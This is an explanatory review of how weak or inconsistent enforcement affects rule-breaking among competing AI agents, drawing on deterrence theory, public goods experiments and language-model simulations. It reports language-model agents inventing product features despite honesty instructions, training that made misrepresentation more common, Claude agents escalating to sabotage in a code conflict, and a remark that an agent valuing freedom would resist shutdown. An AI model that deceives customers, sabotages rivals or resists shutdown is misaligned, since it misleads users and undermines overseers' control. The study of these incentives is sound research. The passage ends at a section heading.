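# How Lenient Oversight Affects Escalation and Rule-Breaking Among Competing AI Agents

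## Overseers, penalties and the meaning of leniency

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. Companies and individuals run agents on marketplaces and social media, where they compete with other people's agents for customers or attention. Whether agents follow the rules of these places may depend on how strictly and evenly the rules are enforced.

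*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates a platform on which 16 to 64 marketing agents each receive a product to promote and write one post a round. A panel of 64 simulated users reads the posts, and each user votes for one or abstains. An agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. Its instructions include advertising standards modelled on Meta's, the first of which forbids misrepresenting a product. Any agent may report a rival for breaking the standards, and the platform may then remove the rival, which earns nothing afterwards.

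Competition can reward agents for breaking the rules. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had competing language models write product listings and found fabrication rates of 63 to 80%, despite instructions to be honest. When the same models had to choose, as buyers, between an honest listing and one with invented features, every model preferred the invented one in about 80% of cases or more.

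The overseer detects violations of a rule and decides on the penalties. It can be a person, a program, an AI model or an institution. Several parties can also share the work, as in the marketing simulation, where the agents detect false posts and the platform decides on the penalties. A penalty for breaking a rule is called a sanction. It is a central sanction when one designated authority imposes it, and peer punishment when the participants impose it on one another, often at some loss to themselves.

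### How enforcement falls short of the rule

Leniency is enforcement weaker than the stated rule. An overseer can become lenient in several ways, and Meta's policing of its human advertisers illustrates all of them. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a November 2025 article in which Horwitz described internal Meta documents on fraud.

Oversight most commonly becomes lenient when the overseer misses violations. By a 2023 estimate, Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Such misses lower the certainty of a penalty, which is the probability that the overseer detects and punishes a violation. The severity, or size, of the penalty can also be low. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If fraud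 was more likely than not but below that threshold, Meta charged the advertiser higher rates instead. Penalties can also be delayed. Reuters checked five accounts that an internal report had singled out for the number of complaints against them, and found two still live more than six months later. Meta also excused early offences, blocking a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud. And it treated advertisers unequally, allowing some big spenders to collect more than 500 strikes without being removed. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view" and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

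Tolerating some apparent violations can protect honest agents. The platform in the study by Yang and colleagues never learns which claims are true. It sees only complaints, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A strong penalty proportional to complaints reduced honest sellers' sales by 9%. When the platform forgave complaints up to roughly the rate that mistakes alone would produce, honest sellers lost no sales. An overseer that cannot observe the truth has to let some violations pass or punish some innocent agents. A high bar of proof, such as Meta's 95%, is partly a choice to let more violations pass to avoid punishing innocent agents.

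Consistency, the degree to which similar violations get similar penalties, is separate from an overseer's average harshness. Suppose two overseers each handle 100 false posts, half from small sellers and half from large ones. The first takes 10 votes from the author for every post. The second takes 20 votes for each small seller's post and none for the large sellers' posts, so both average 10 votes per violation. If a false claim wins its author 8 votes, every liar loses 2 votes overall under the first overseer, but large sellers keep all 8 under the second. If the second overseer instead tossed a coin for each post to decide between 20 votes and none, an agent that weighed only averages would have no reason to behave differently under the two overseers. Experiments are needed to establish whether real agents, human or artificial, are that indifferent to arbitrary treatment.

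### Erosion and escalation

Norm erosion is a fall in compliance with a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, because violations go unpunished or become common. For example, three of sixteen marketing agents might make a false claim in the first round and ten in the eighth, with the later claims about as bad as the early ones. People show a mild form of this effect. In the experiments in *Why people follow rules*, a 1% increase in the violations that participants had seen their peers commit raised their own later rule-breaking by 0.12%, when those peers were no longer present. Seeing the rule broken did not change how participants viewed compliance, but it made violations seem less inappropriate to them.

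Escalation requires only two agents, each answering the other's act with a more harmful one. For example, one agent exaggerates, its rival responds with a false report, and the first then makes a threat. The rest of the group may continue to obey the rule. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents in conflict over shared code is an example of escalation, in which some agents went as far as sabotage.

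A count of violations does not distinguish erosion from escalation. *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* gives the example of a 70 mph zone, where a driver at 75 and a driver at 100 both break the limit. Nor does a high count mean that rule-breaking has spread. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) recorded 917 crimes in a simulated town of ten AI agents, but a single agent committed 827 of them. A researcher also needs to know how many agents broke the rule, how badly, and in response to what.

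### The public goods game

Marketing agents all benefit when a platform's users believe what they read, but each can gain by exaggerating while the others don't. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by defecting but all are worse off if everyone does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists social dilemmas among the forms of conflict expected between advanced AI agents with different goals.

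The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Players receive some tokens, choose how many to put into a shared pot, and split the pot equally after the experimenter has multiplied it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who ran the game with language models, give the payoff of player i in a form equivalent to this:

payoffᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + m × C / N

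Here e is the endowment, cᵢ the player's own contribution, m the multiplier, C the total of all contributions and N the size of the group. The multiplier must be greater than 1, so that each token contributed makes the group richer, and less than N, so that the player who contributes a token gets back less than a token.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, which is equivalent to multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it equally. If contributions total 60 tokens, as in the classroom example in CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, the pot grows to 96 and each player receives 24.

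| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Gets from the pot | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 24 | 39 |

D gave the least and earned the most. If D had contributed all 20 tokens, D would have earned 30 and each of the others would have earned 6 more. Each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything, but keeps only 20 if nobody contributes. Free-riding means taking a share of the common benefit without contributing, and it always earns the individual player more than contributing does.

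Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable. In a second stage, Fehr and Gächter let players assign punishment points after seeing one another's contributions. Each point removed a tenth of the target's income from the round, and the first point cost the punisher one token. If A, B and C each assign D one point, D's income falls from 39 tokens to 27.3, less than the 30 that full contribution would have brought. If only two of them do, D keeps 31.2 and still gains by free-riding. Each of the three would rather let the other two pay to punish D, so punishing creates the same dilemma as contributing.

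A central overseer faces a different limit, its budget for punishment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts five language-model agents into the game with the same multiplier and makes one of them manager. The manager has 10 tokens to spend on punishment, and each token spent removes 3 from the agent it targets. With five players, an agent that withholds its whole endowment comes out 13.6 tokens ahead, so the manager needs 5 tokens to cancel that gain and can do so for only two complete free-riders. With three, even a manager that meant to be strict would be lenient because it lacked the tokens to punish them all fully.

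The game contains no written prohibition, and a player who keeps the tokens disappoints the others without deceiving anyone. A marketing agent that invents a product feature has broken an explicit rule, so applying results on contributions to rule-breaking requires some care.

### What a penalty is to a software agent

A fine works on people because they would rather keep the money. For software, the word "penalty" covers several quite different events.

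During training, a penalty is a lower reward. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring acts more frequent and low-scoring ones rarer, so the model doesn't need to remember the episode. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, showed that this process can also make misrepresentation more common. They had two small open models write competing sales pitches, let simulated customers choose, and trained the models on the winners. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other, although both had instructions to be truthful. The rates are low, but they rose without anyone intending to reward lying. A penalty for false claims could counteract this through the same procedure for as long as training lasts.

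Agents already at work on a platform mostly learn of a penalty, such as a lower star rating or a loss of credits, as text in their context, which the model reads before it acts. This text can be lost. Ye and Steinhardt's agents keep only their five most recent rounds, so a fine in round one would be gone by round seven. Agents can also see a penalty and barely change their behavior. The merchant agents of Yang and colleagues went on inventing product features at almost the same rate when the platform's penalty cut their rating and sales. They changed when each fall in rating also triggered a short note with an instruction to reconsider what might have caused it. With the note kept in memory, fabrication dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 in the other two. The fabrication rate stayed near one half when a prompt only explained the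 penalty every round.

Removing a permission or excluding the agent requires no such response, because an agent that cannot post cannot post a false claim. Blocking a harmful act before it takes effect goes further and is prevention, whereas deterrence discourages violations through the threat of a later penalty. Exclusion may deter the remaining agents, but only if they know about it and learn from it. In the marketing simulation, they see a list of banned agents without the reasons.

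Finally, the penalty can fall on the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent. Meta, for example, charges suspected fraudsters higher advertising rates. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that agents be backed by registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they do. The agent may never detect such a penalty. Any change in its behavior comes from the operator, who can rewrite its instructions, retrain it or withdraw it.

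Legal scholars disagree about how well human-style enforcement can work on AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that it transfers badly because AI agents need not share human interests, and that building such interests in would be hazardous because an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that incentives can work on an agent that feels neither fear nor pain, as long as it behaves in ways that tend to bring about a goal. A later study in the simulated town suggests that the effect of a penalty depends on whether it obstructs the agent's goal. The chief offender received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the sanctioned agent's next crime was one simulated hour. The chief offender's profile instructions were to stir up conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict in its reasoning,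 so the sanctions did not obstruct its goal. A marketing agent instructed to maximise votes does lose something it is pursuing when the platform takes votes away, so a penalty is more likely to work on it, provided that the agent connects the loss with the false claim.

Evidence about lenient enforcement comes from several fields, and they establish different things. Mathematical models of deterrence show what a calculating agent would do, under assumptions that may not fit a language model. Laboratory experiments with people can identify causes by changing one feature of enforcement at a time, but the subjects' behavior also reflects a dislike of losing money and a concern for what others think. Sport provides many real decisions by referees facing determined competitors, but the players, officials and stakes all vary at once. In simulations where agents learn by trial and error, researchers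 can observe how a penalty acts as a training signal, though the simulated worlds are very simple. Experiments with language-model agents come closest to the systems at issue, but their results can depend on the choice of model or a few lines of prompt. Incidents in deployed systems are more realistic than the experiments, but researchers can almost never compare them with cases that differ only in how strict the overseer was.

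## What theory predicts when enforcement weakens

Economists usually model rule-breaking as a calculation of costs and benefits. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and not in their basic motives. A person commits an offence if it offers a higher expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. (Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability.) Let g be the gain from a violation, p the certainty of a penalty and F its severity. An agent that cares only about average gains and losses breaks the rule when

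g > p × F

Suppose a false claim wins a marketing agent 8 votes and the platform takes 20 votes from every liar it detects. If it detects half of them, the expected penalty is 10 votes, more than the agent gains by lying, so the agent stays honest. If it detects 30%, the expected penalty is only 6 votes, and the agent lies. The agent's choice changes at a detection rate of 40%, so a fall from 90% to 50% would make no difference to it. On a platform where agents stand to gain different amounts, the number of liars would rise more gradually as enforcement weakened. Researchers have since applied the same calculation to crime in simulated towns of AI agents.

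In this formula, a 10% cut in certainty weakens deterrence as much as a 10% cut in severity. But Becker showed that agents that like risk respond more to certainty, and those that dislike it respond more to severity. Judges commonly held that certainty deters more, which in Becker's model implies that offenders like risk. Experiments with people have tested the judges' belief. The theory doesn't predict whether a given language model will respond more to certainty or to severity.

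Catching offenders costs money, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, Becker's cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few and punish them extremely heavily. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high, so a severe rule can lead to lenient enforcement.

### Small offences and large ones

Heavy penalties cause another problem when agents can choose how badly to break a rule. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. The thief faces no marginal deterrence, Stigler's term for the extra expected penalty that discourages an offender from committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one.

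Suppose a mild exaggeration wins an agent 2 votes and an invented medical benefit wins 8. The platform detects 30% of both and deducts 20 votes each time, so the average penalty for either lie is 6 votes. The exaggeration loses the agent 4 votes overall, but the invention still gains it 2, so the uniform penalty deters only the smaller lie. If the platform instead deducts 10 votes for the exaggeration and 40 for the invention, the average penalties become 3 and 12, and both lies lose votes overall. Halving the penalty for the exaggeration does no harm here, because the average penalty of 3 votes still exceeds the gain of 2.

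American sentencing roughly follows this pattern. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* combines data on a sample of US inmates with 50 years of state-level measures and finds that more serious offences carry longer sentences. This is evidence of how legislatures and courts set penalties, and only indirect evidence of how offenders respond to them.

Stigler also argued that punishing innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between the prospects of the guilty and the innocent. If q is the probability that the overseer punishes an agent that has complied, a violation pays when

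g > (p − q) × F

If a platform accepts weaker evidence and raises its detection rate from 30% to 50%, but also starts fining 20% of honest agents, it gains no deterrence. Breaking the rules still increases an agent's chance of being fined by 30 percentage points.

### When the overseer responds to the agents

Becker's condition treats the certainty of punishment as fixed, but an overseer may inspect less when it expects few violations. The inspection game includes this response by having an agent choose whether to comply or violate while an overseer simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. If there is a violation, an inspection always detects it. Inspecting lowers the overseer's payoff by c, and catching a violation raises it by b, where b > c. The agent gains g from a violation but loses F if caught, where F > g.

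No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the overseer always inspects, the agent complies, and the inspections are wasted. If the overseer then stops, the agent starts to violate, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In the equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. The agent is indifferent when its gain equals the expected penalty, and the overseer is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of looking:

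inspection rate = g / F

violation rate = c / b

With g = 1, c = 1, b = 5 and a penalty of 2, the overseer inspects half the time and the agent violates 20% of the time. If the penalty rises to 10, the overseer inspects only 10% of the time, and the agent still violates 20% of the time. The heavier penalty reduces inspections but not violations, as the title of Tsebelis (1990), *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, states. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the gain from crime doesn't affect the violation rate either.

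If this model is right, lighter penalties are fairly harmless because the overseer makes up for them by inspecting more. It is much more damaging for the overseer to care less about catching violators. If b, the value it places on catching them, falls from 5 to 2, the violation rate rises from 20% to 50%. Easier inspection lowers the violation rate, which is encouraging for automated monitoring.

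Economists have disputed the assumptions behind this result. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews the main reply, by Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen, who argued that police announce a policy first and then keep to it. Under that assumption, the size of the penalty affects compliance because the inspection rate doesn't adjust to it. Suppose the overseer in the example commits to inspecting 11% of the time with a penalty of 10. The agent expects to lose 1.1 by violating and gain only 1, so it always complies. If the penalty fell to 5 and the inspection rate stayed the same, the expected loss would be 0.55 and the agent would always violate.

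A commitment to inspect is hard to keep. When every agent complies, each inspection uses the overseer's resources and finds nothing, so the overseer has a reason to skip the next one. A platform can write a fixed inspection rate into its software, which may make its commitment more believable than a police chief's, although whoever runs the platform can rewrite the software.

An overseer that can't commit to a policy in advance may still build a reputation for enforcement. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* models owners who can fight, at a loss to themselves, anyone who tries to take their property. Deterrence can often evolve if would-be takers know only what the owner did last time, because fighting now discourages the next attempt. It breaks down if they can learn the owner's exact strategy. Publishing a detailed enforcement policy is therefore safer for an overseer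 that has to follow it than for one that can depart from it.

Tsebelis's result also requires that the overseer gain nothing from the penalty. If the overseer keeps the fines, catching a violator is worth b + F to it, and the violation rate becomes c / (b + F). In the example, raising the fine from 2 to 10 would cut violations from about 14% to 7%. An overseer that earns money from violators who stay in business has a weaker motive to catch them. When Meta bans suspected fraudsters, for example, it gives up the higher rates it charges them.

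Franckx let the agent choose among several degrees of violation and found that both sides of the dispute were partly right. In the mixed equilibria, small changes in the fines alter the inspection rate but not the agent's behavior, while large changes can shift the agent to different degrees of violation. If an inspection costs more than catching even the worst violator is worth, the overseer never inspects, and fines have no effect at any level. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilt the inspection game around findings mainly from the UK, concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending, but less reliably than rewarding people who obey the law.

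### Too few sanctions for the violators

Having too few sanctions, as the manager did in the public goods game, can also cause violations to spread. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, described the process in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), drawing on a model he developed with Beau Kilmer. In a quiet classroom, a teacher can give full attention to one child who throws a spitball. In an unruly classroom, the same teacher is busy breaking up a fight, and the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. The same class and teacher can end up in either state, depending on accidents at the start of the year.

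Suppose an overseer can impose K sanctions a round and picks its targets at random from V violators. If V is no greater than K, it punishes them all. Otherwise each violator faces a probability of K/V, and violation pays when g > (K/V) × F, which rearranges to

V > K × F / g

The right-hand side is the tipping point. With 100 agents, a penalty of 10 and a gain of 1, the tipping point is 50 violators if the overseer can impose 5 sanctions a round. If budget cuts reduce that to 2 sanctions, the tipping point falls to 20.

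| Violators | Expected penalty with 5 sanctions | Expected penalty with 2 sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose 30 out of 100 agents are breaking a rule, and all 100 respond only to expected gains and losses, with no loyalty to the norm. With 5 sanctions a round, each violator expects to lose 1.7 for a gain of 1, so some stop. The same number of sanctions then falls on fewer violators, which raises the expected penalty until the rest stop too. With 2 sanctions a round, the original 30 expect to lose only 0.7. Other agents join them, which lowers the expected penalty further, and the norm erodes until all 100 are violating the rule.

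Returning to the old budget would not restore compliance. With all 100 agents violating, 5 sanctions a round produce an expected penalty of 0.5, which gives no agent a reason to stop. The overseer would need more than 10 sanctions a round to make compliance the better choice, although it could go back to 5 once the number of violators had fallen well below 50. Kleiman and Kilmer's model therefore implies that temporary increases and temporary lapses in enforcement can both have lasting effects.

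The number of penalties imposed is a poor guide to strictness in such a system. The overseer with 2 sanctions available uses both in every round, while one with 11 eventually uses none. *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Justice Department, similarly argues that very lenient and very severe penalties both result in little actual punishment, while moderate ones result in more.

Kleiman also showed how an overseer can restore compliance without a larger budget. In the example, Al and Bob each save $10 by breaking a rule that carries a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, less than the $10 saved, so both do. If the authority announces that it will punish Al whenever both violate, Al complies because breaking the rule would bring a certain penalty. Bob would then be the only violator, so he complies too. In theory, the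 authority can extend this to a ranked list of any length, because nobody wants to be the first violator on it.

Such a list treats identical violations differently, but it deters better than an even-handed lottery because the agents know the order in advance. Its success also depends on each agent believing that those above it will comply. In the simulated town where one agent committed most of the crimes, if an overseer with one sanction per round had put that agent first, it would have absorbed every sanction and the others could have offended freely. An agent that penalties don't deter therefore belongs at the bottom of the list, where it receives only the sanctions that no other agent has drawn.

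A limited budget can also pay for rewards. *First carrot, then stick* analyses a policy that rewards cooperators while they are rare and switches to punishing defectors once those are rare. The budget is then split among few recipients, so each reward or punishment is large. Below a certain budget per head, even this policy fails and everyone ends up defecting.

### Competition for rank

In the models so far, an agent gains the same amount from a violation whatever its rivals do. But competing agents often care about their position relative to others, so a rival's unpunished violation can increase what an agent loses by staying honest. Whether it does depends on how the contest distributes rewards.

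Four agents compete in a contest where any liar beats any honest agent and chance settles ties. In one version the agent in first place wins 10, and in the other the agent in last place loses 10. In the second version, if all four are honest, each has a one-in-four chance of finishing last. An agent that lies alone removes that risk, for an expected gain of 2.5. If all three rivals are already lying, an honest agent is certain to finish last. Lying too cuts the risk to one in four, for an expected gain of 7.5.

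| Rivals already lying | Gain from lying if first place wins 10 | Gain from lying if last place loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Suppose the expected penalty for a lie is 3. If only the last-placed agent loses, four honest agents have no reason to start lying. But if one lies and goes unpunished, the others' gain from lying rises to 3.3, which exceeds the penalty. Each further liar raises the gain again, until all four lie. If only the first-placed agent wins, lying is worthwhile from the start, but it becomes less attractive with each additional liar, and the fourth agent does better by staying honest. A single tolerated violation is therefore most dangerous where the lowest-ranked agents lose their place, for example because a firm shuts down its worst-performing agents each month. If the overseer can also impose only a limited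 number of sanctions, each new liar lowers the expected penalty as well as raising the gain.

### The case for forgiveness

Some leniency helps when overseers or agents can mistake compliance for a violation. Suppose a platform judges sellers by their buyers' reviews. An honest seller gets a bad review 10% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time, and dishonesty gains a seller 1 per round. If the platform punishes after a single bad review, dishonesty raises a seller's chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 2.5 to deter it. At that penalty, an honest seller loses about 0.25 a round on average to mistaken punishment. If the platform instead reads two independent reviews and punishes only when both are bad, it punishes 25% of dishonest sellers and 1% of honest ones. The penalty must now exceed about 4.2, but honest sellers lose only about 0.04 a round.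 The platform can therefore let more violations pass and harm honest sellers less while still deterring dishonesty, but only if it can impose the heavier penalty.

Mistakes do more damage when agents punish one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives the payoffs as years in jail. If both cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three.

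Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. If one misreads a cooperative move as a defection, it retaliates. The other copies the retaliation, and the two then take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Each player's sentence alternates between zero and three years, averaging 1.5 years instead of the 1 year each would get if both kept cooperating.

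Generous tit-for-tat ends such feuds by sometimes ignoring a defection. If each player forgives a third of the time, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. Too much forgiveness, however, invites deliberate defection. A player who defects once avoids a year in prison but serves two extra years in the next round if the other retaliates, so the defector gains on average only if the other player forgives more than half the time.

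Feuds can also escalate. If every reply does 1.5 times as much harm as the one before, the fifth reply does 7.6 times as much as the original act. Forgiving a third of the time only keeps the expected harm level from one reply to the next, while forgiving half the time reduces it by a quarter with each reply. Forgiving that often no longer makes defection profitable, because the reprisals are harsher.

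Edward Green and Robert Porter applied related reasoning to cartels in 1984. The firms in their model agree to restrict output, but they observe only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. When the price drops below a trigger level, they start a price war and return to cooperation after a fixed period. No firm cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off price wars, because cheating would be profitable if low prices never led to one. When observation is noisy, deterring cheating requires sometimes punishing the innocent, and the firms limit the resulting losses by limiting the length of each war.

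A central authority can build forgiveness into its penalties by making them depend on an agent's record. Harré adds λ × k years to the sentence of a player who defects, where k is the number of defections on that player's record and λ sets the severity. Before this penalty, defecting always saves a player one year, so the player is worse off defecting once λ × k exceeds 1. With λ at 0.4, a player with two defections on record still gains by defecting again, but a player with three loses. The record can also fade with time, so that an occasional lapse doesn't count forever. Harré argues that AI systems that plan ahead would avoid building up a record even if the first penalties were light.

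Stigler argued for light first penalties on statistical grounds. A first offence may be close to an accident, and the longer the authority observes someone, the better it can estimate that person's lasting tendency to offend. This argument assumes that the record stays attached to the offender. An agent whose operator can open a new account after every second offence would never face the later, heavier penalties.

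### Axelrod's norms game

When agents enforce a rule themselves, an agent that punishes a violation gives something up to do so. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulations and ran them for much longer. Twenty agents each get chances to defect. When one defects, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the defection may punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Each agent has a boldness, which is the highest risk of being seen that it will accept when defecting, and a vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, agents with scores well above average produce two copies of themselves, those with scores well below average disappear, and random mutations alter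 some of the copies.

In Axelrod's model, an agent gains 3 points by defecting, and each of the 19 others has a 10% chance of seeing it. The expected punishment exceeds that gain once the others punish about 18% of the defections they see, so a little vengefulness is enough to deter. But an agent that leaves the punishing to others saves 2 points each time and enjoys the same protection. Agents therefore become less vengeful, those that defect more readily prosper, and the norm against defection collapses. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but Axelrod inferred that collapse was the usual long-run outcome. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

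Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. This established the norm in all five of his runs. In Galan and Izquierdo's longer runs, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed later. They traced the collapse to the norm's own success, because when boldness is very low, agents defect only when hardly anyone can see them, and an agent that fails to punish is then unlikely to be caught either. Forgiving agents gain a small advantage and multiply, and by the time bolder agents appear, too few are willing to punish them. Likewise, the overseer in the inspection game has little reason to keep looking when it finds nothing.

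The metanorm result was fragile in other ways. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm's costs and penalties by ten, which they considered more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate, or when they chose which agents to copy by comparing random pairs. Because the result depends on such details, a platform can't use it to predict how long a norm among real agents would last, but it does show one way such a norm could fail.

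More elaborate peer punishment doesn't necessarily reduce crime. *A double-edged sword* simulated an inspection game in which punishers could differ in how much they spent on sanctions. Over a wide range of temptations to offend, varied spending produced more criminals than uniform punishment, partly because it was no better at eliminating agents that left the punishing to others.

When the metanorm was in force, raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 led the norm to survive in almost every run, the opposite of what Becker's condition would suggest. The larger reward kept a few agents defecting where others could see them, so agents that failed to punish were more likely to be caught, and vengefulness stayed high. A platform that relies on its agents to report one another might get the same benefit more safely by planting occasional false posts and checking which agents report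 them.

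## Laboratory experiments on the strength and certainty of penalties

In Axelrod's simulations, the norm collapsed because agents lost points by punishing others and gained nothing. People in laboratory experiments often punish anyway, even when they will never again meet the person they punished.

### Adding and removing peer punishment

In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, 112 students played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it. Some groups of four stayed together. In the other sessions, the experimenters reshuffled 24 players into new groups of four every round, so a player who paid to punish a free-rider had almost no chance of benefiting from that person's later contributions. If all the players had cared only about money, and had known this about one another, nobody would have punished, and nobody would have contributed even when punishment was possible.

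The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were very different from that prediction:

| Groups | Option to punish | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Reshuffled | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it.

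The sessions that removed punishment halfway most closely resemble an overseer becoming lenient. Reshuffled players who started with punishment contributed about 12 tokens a round. Their contributions dropped as soon as they lost the option in round 11, and were just under 2 tokens by round 18. In the session that started without punishment, contributions fell to about 2 tokens, jumped in round 11 when punishment became available but before anyone had used it, and reached 13 by the end. Players were therefore responding to the threat itself, and ten rounds of cooperating under it did not form a lasting habit. Language models may behave differently. Human contributions usually decay in public goods games without punishment, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that those of the open-weight models it tested stayed flat or rose.

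Players who could punish also saw what each member of the group had contributed, whereas the others saw only the total. To check whether this mattered, Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which players saw individual contributions but couldn't punish. Contributions were no higher than when players saw only the total, so detecting free-riders did not raise contributions when nobody could punish them.

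Players generally punished larger shortfalls more heavily. In fixed groups, those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cost them about two thirds of their income for the round, while those close to the average received few. Free-riders could therefore reduce their punishment by contributing a little more, which is the marginal deterrence that Stigler recommended. When players in fixed groups received points after contributing less than everything, they contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

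In round one, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Fixed groups were better off with punishment from round four, but reshuffled groups only from round nine. By the last round, the advantage was roughly 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones. An operator who tried peer punishment for only a few rounds would have concluded that it did harm.

Fehr and Gächter attributed the willingness to punish to anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a player who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. Their median anger rating was 6 on a seven-point scale. Students who imagined being the free-rider expected even more anger from the others. The threat of punishment was credible because people expected angry group members to punish even at their own expense. A software agent that only maximises its reward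 has no such motive, so peer enforcement among agents would have to rely on their instructions or on payment for reporting.

### How well the benefits of peer punishment hold up

A much larger experiment confirms that peer punishment raises contributions, but casts doubt on whether groups usually gain from it. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,100 people recruited online. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of players (2 to 20) and the number of rounds (1 to 30). They matched each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical game that did not.

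On average, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything and nobody spends anything on punishment. In a second wave with 20 new versions of the game, the drop in earnings was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and just short of statistical significance. The effect of punishment in that wave ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain, depending on the version of the game.

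Whether players could talk to one another was more than three times as important as any other feature in predicting whether punishment was worthwhile. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only when players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and coordinate its sanctions, so that it doesn't punish some free-riders too much and others too little.

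The price of punishing and the damage it did each varied from one to four coins, and these differences barely helped to predict earnings. The researchers caution that their statistical model may have missed a real effect. The model also predicted earnings rather than contributions. A heavier sanction may raise earnings by deterring more free-riding, but it also lowers them by destroying more income whenever somebody uses it.

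Alsobay and colleagues also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to forecast the results of the second wave. None did better than the statistical model, and the academics did no better than the laypeople. Platform designers should probably distrust their intuitions about whether agents will be better off if they can penalise one another.

There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment*, Foster, Postma and colleagues (2026) combined studies of borrowers who were jointly responsible for repaying a loan. Of the four mechanisms they examined (punishment, kinship, reciprocity and partner choice), measures of punishment had the strongest association with repayment. The strength of this association varied widely between studies, and lending groups that punish defaulters may differ from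 other groups in other ways.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

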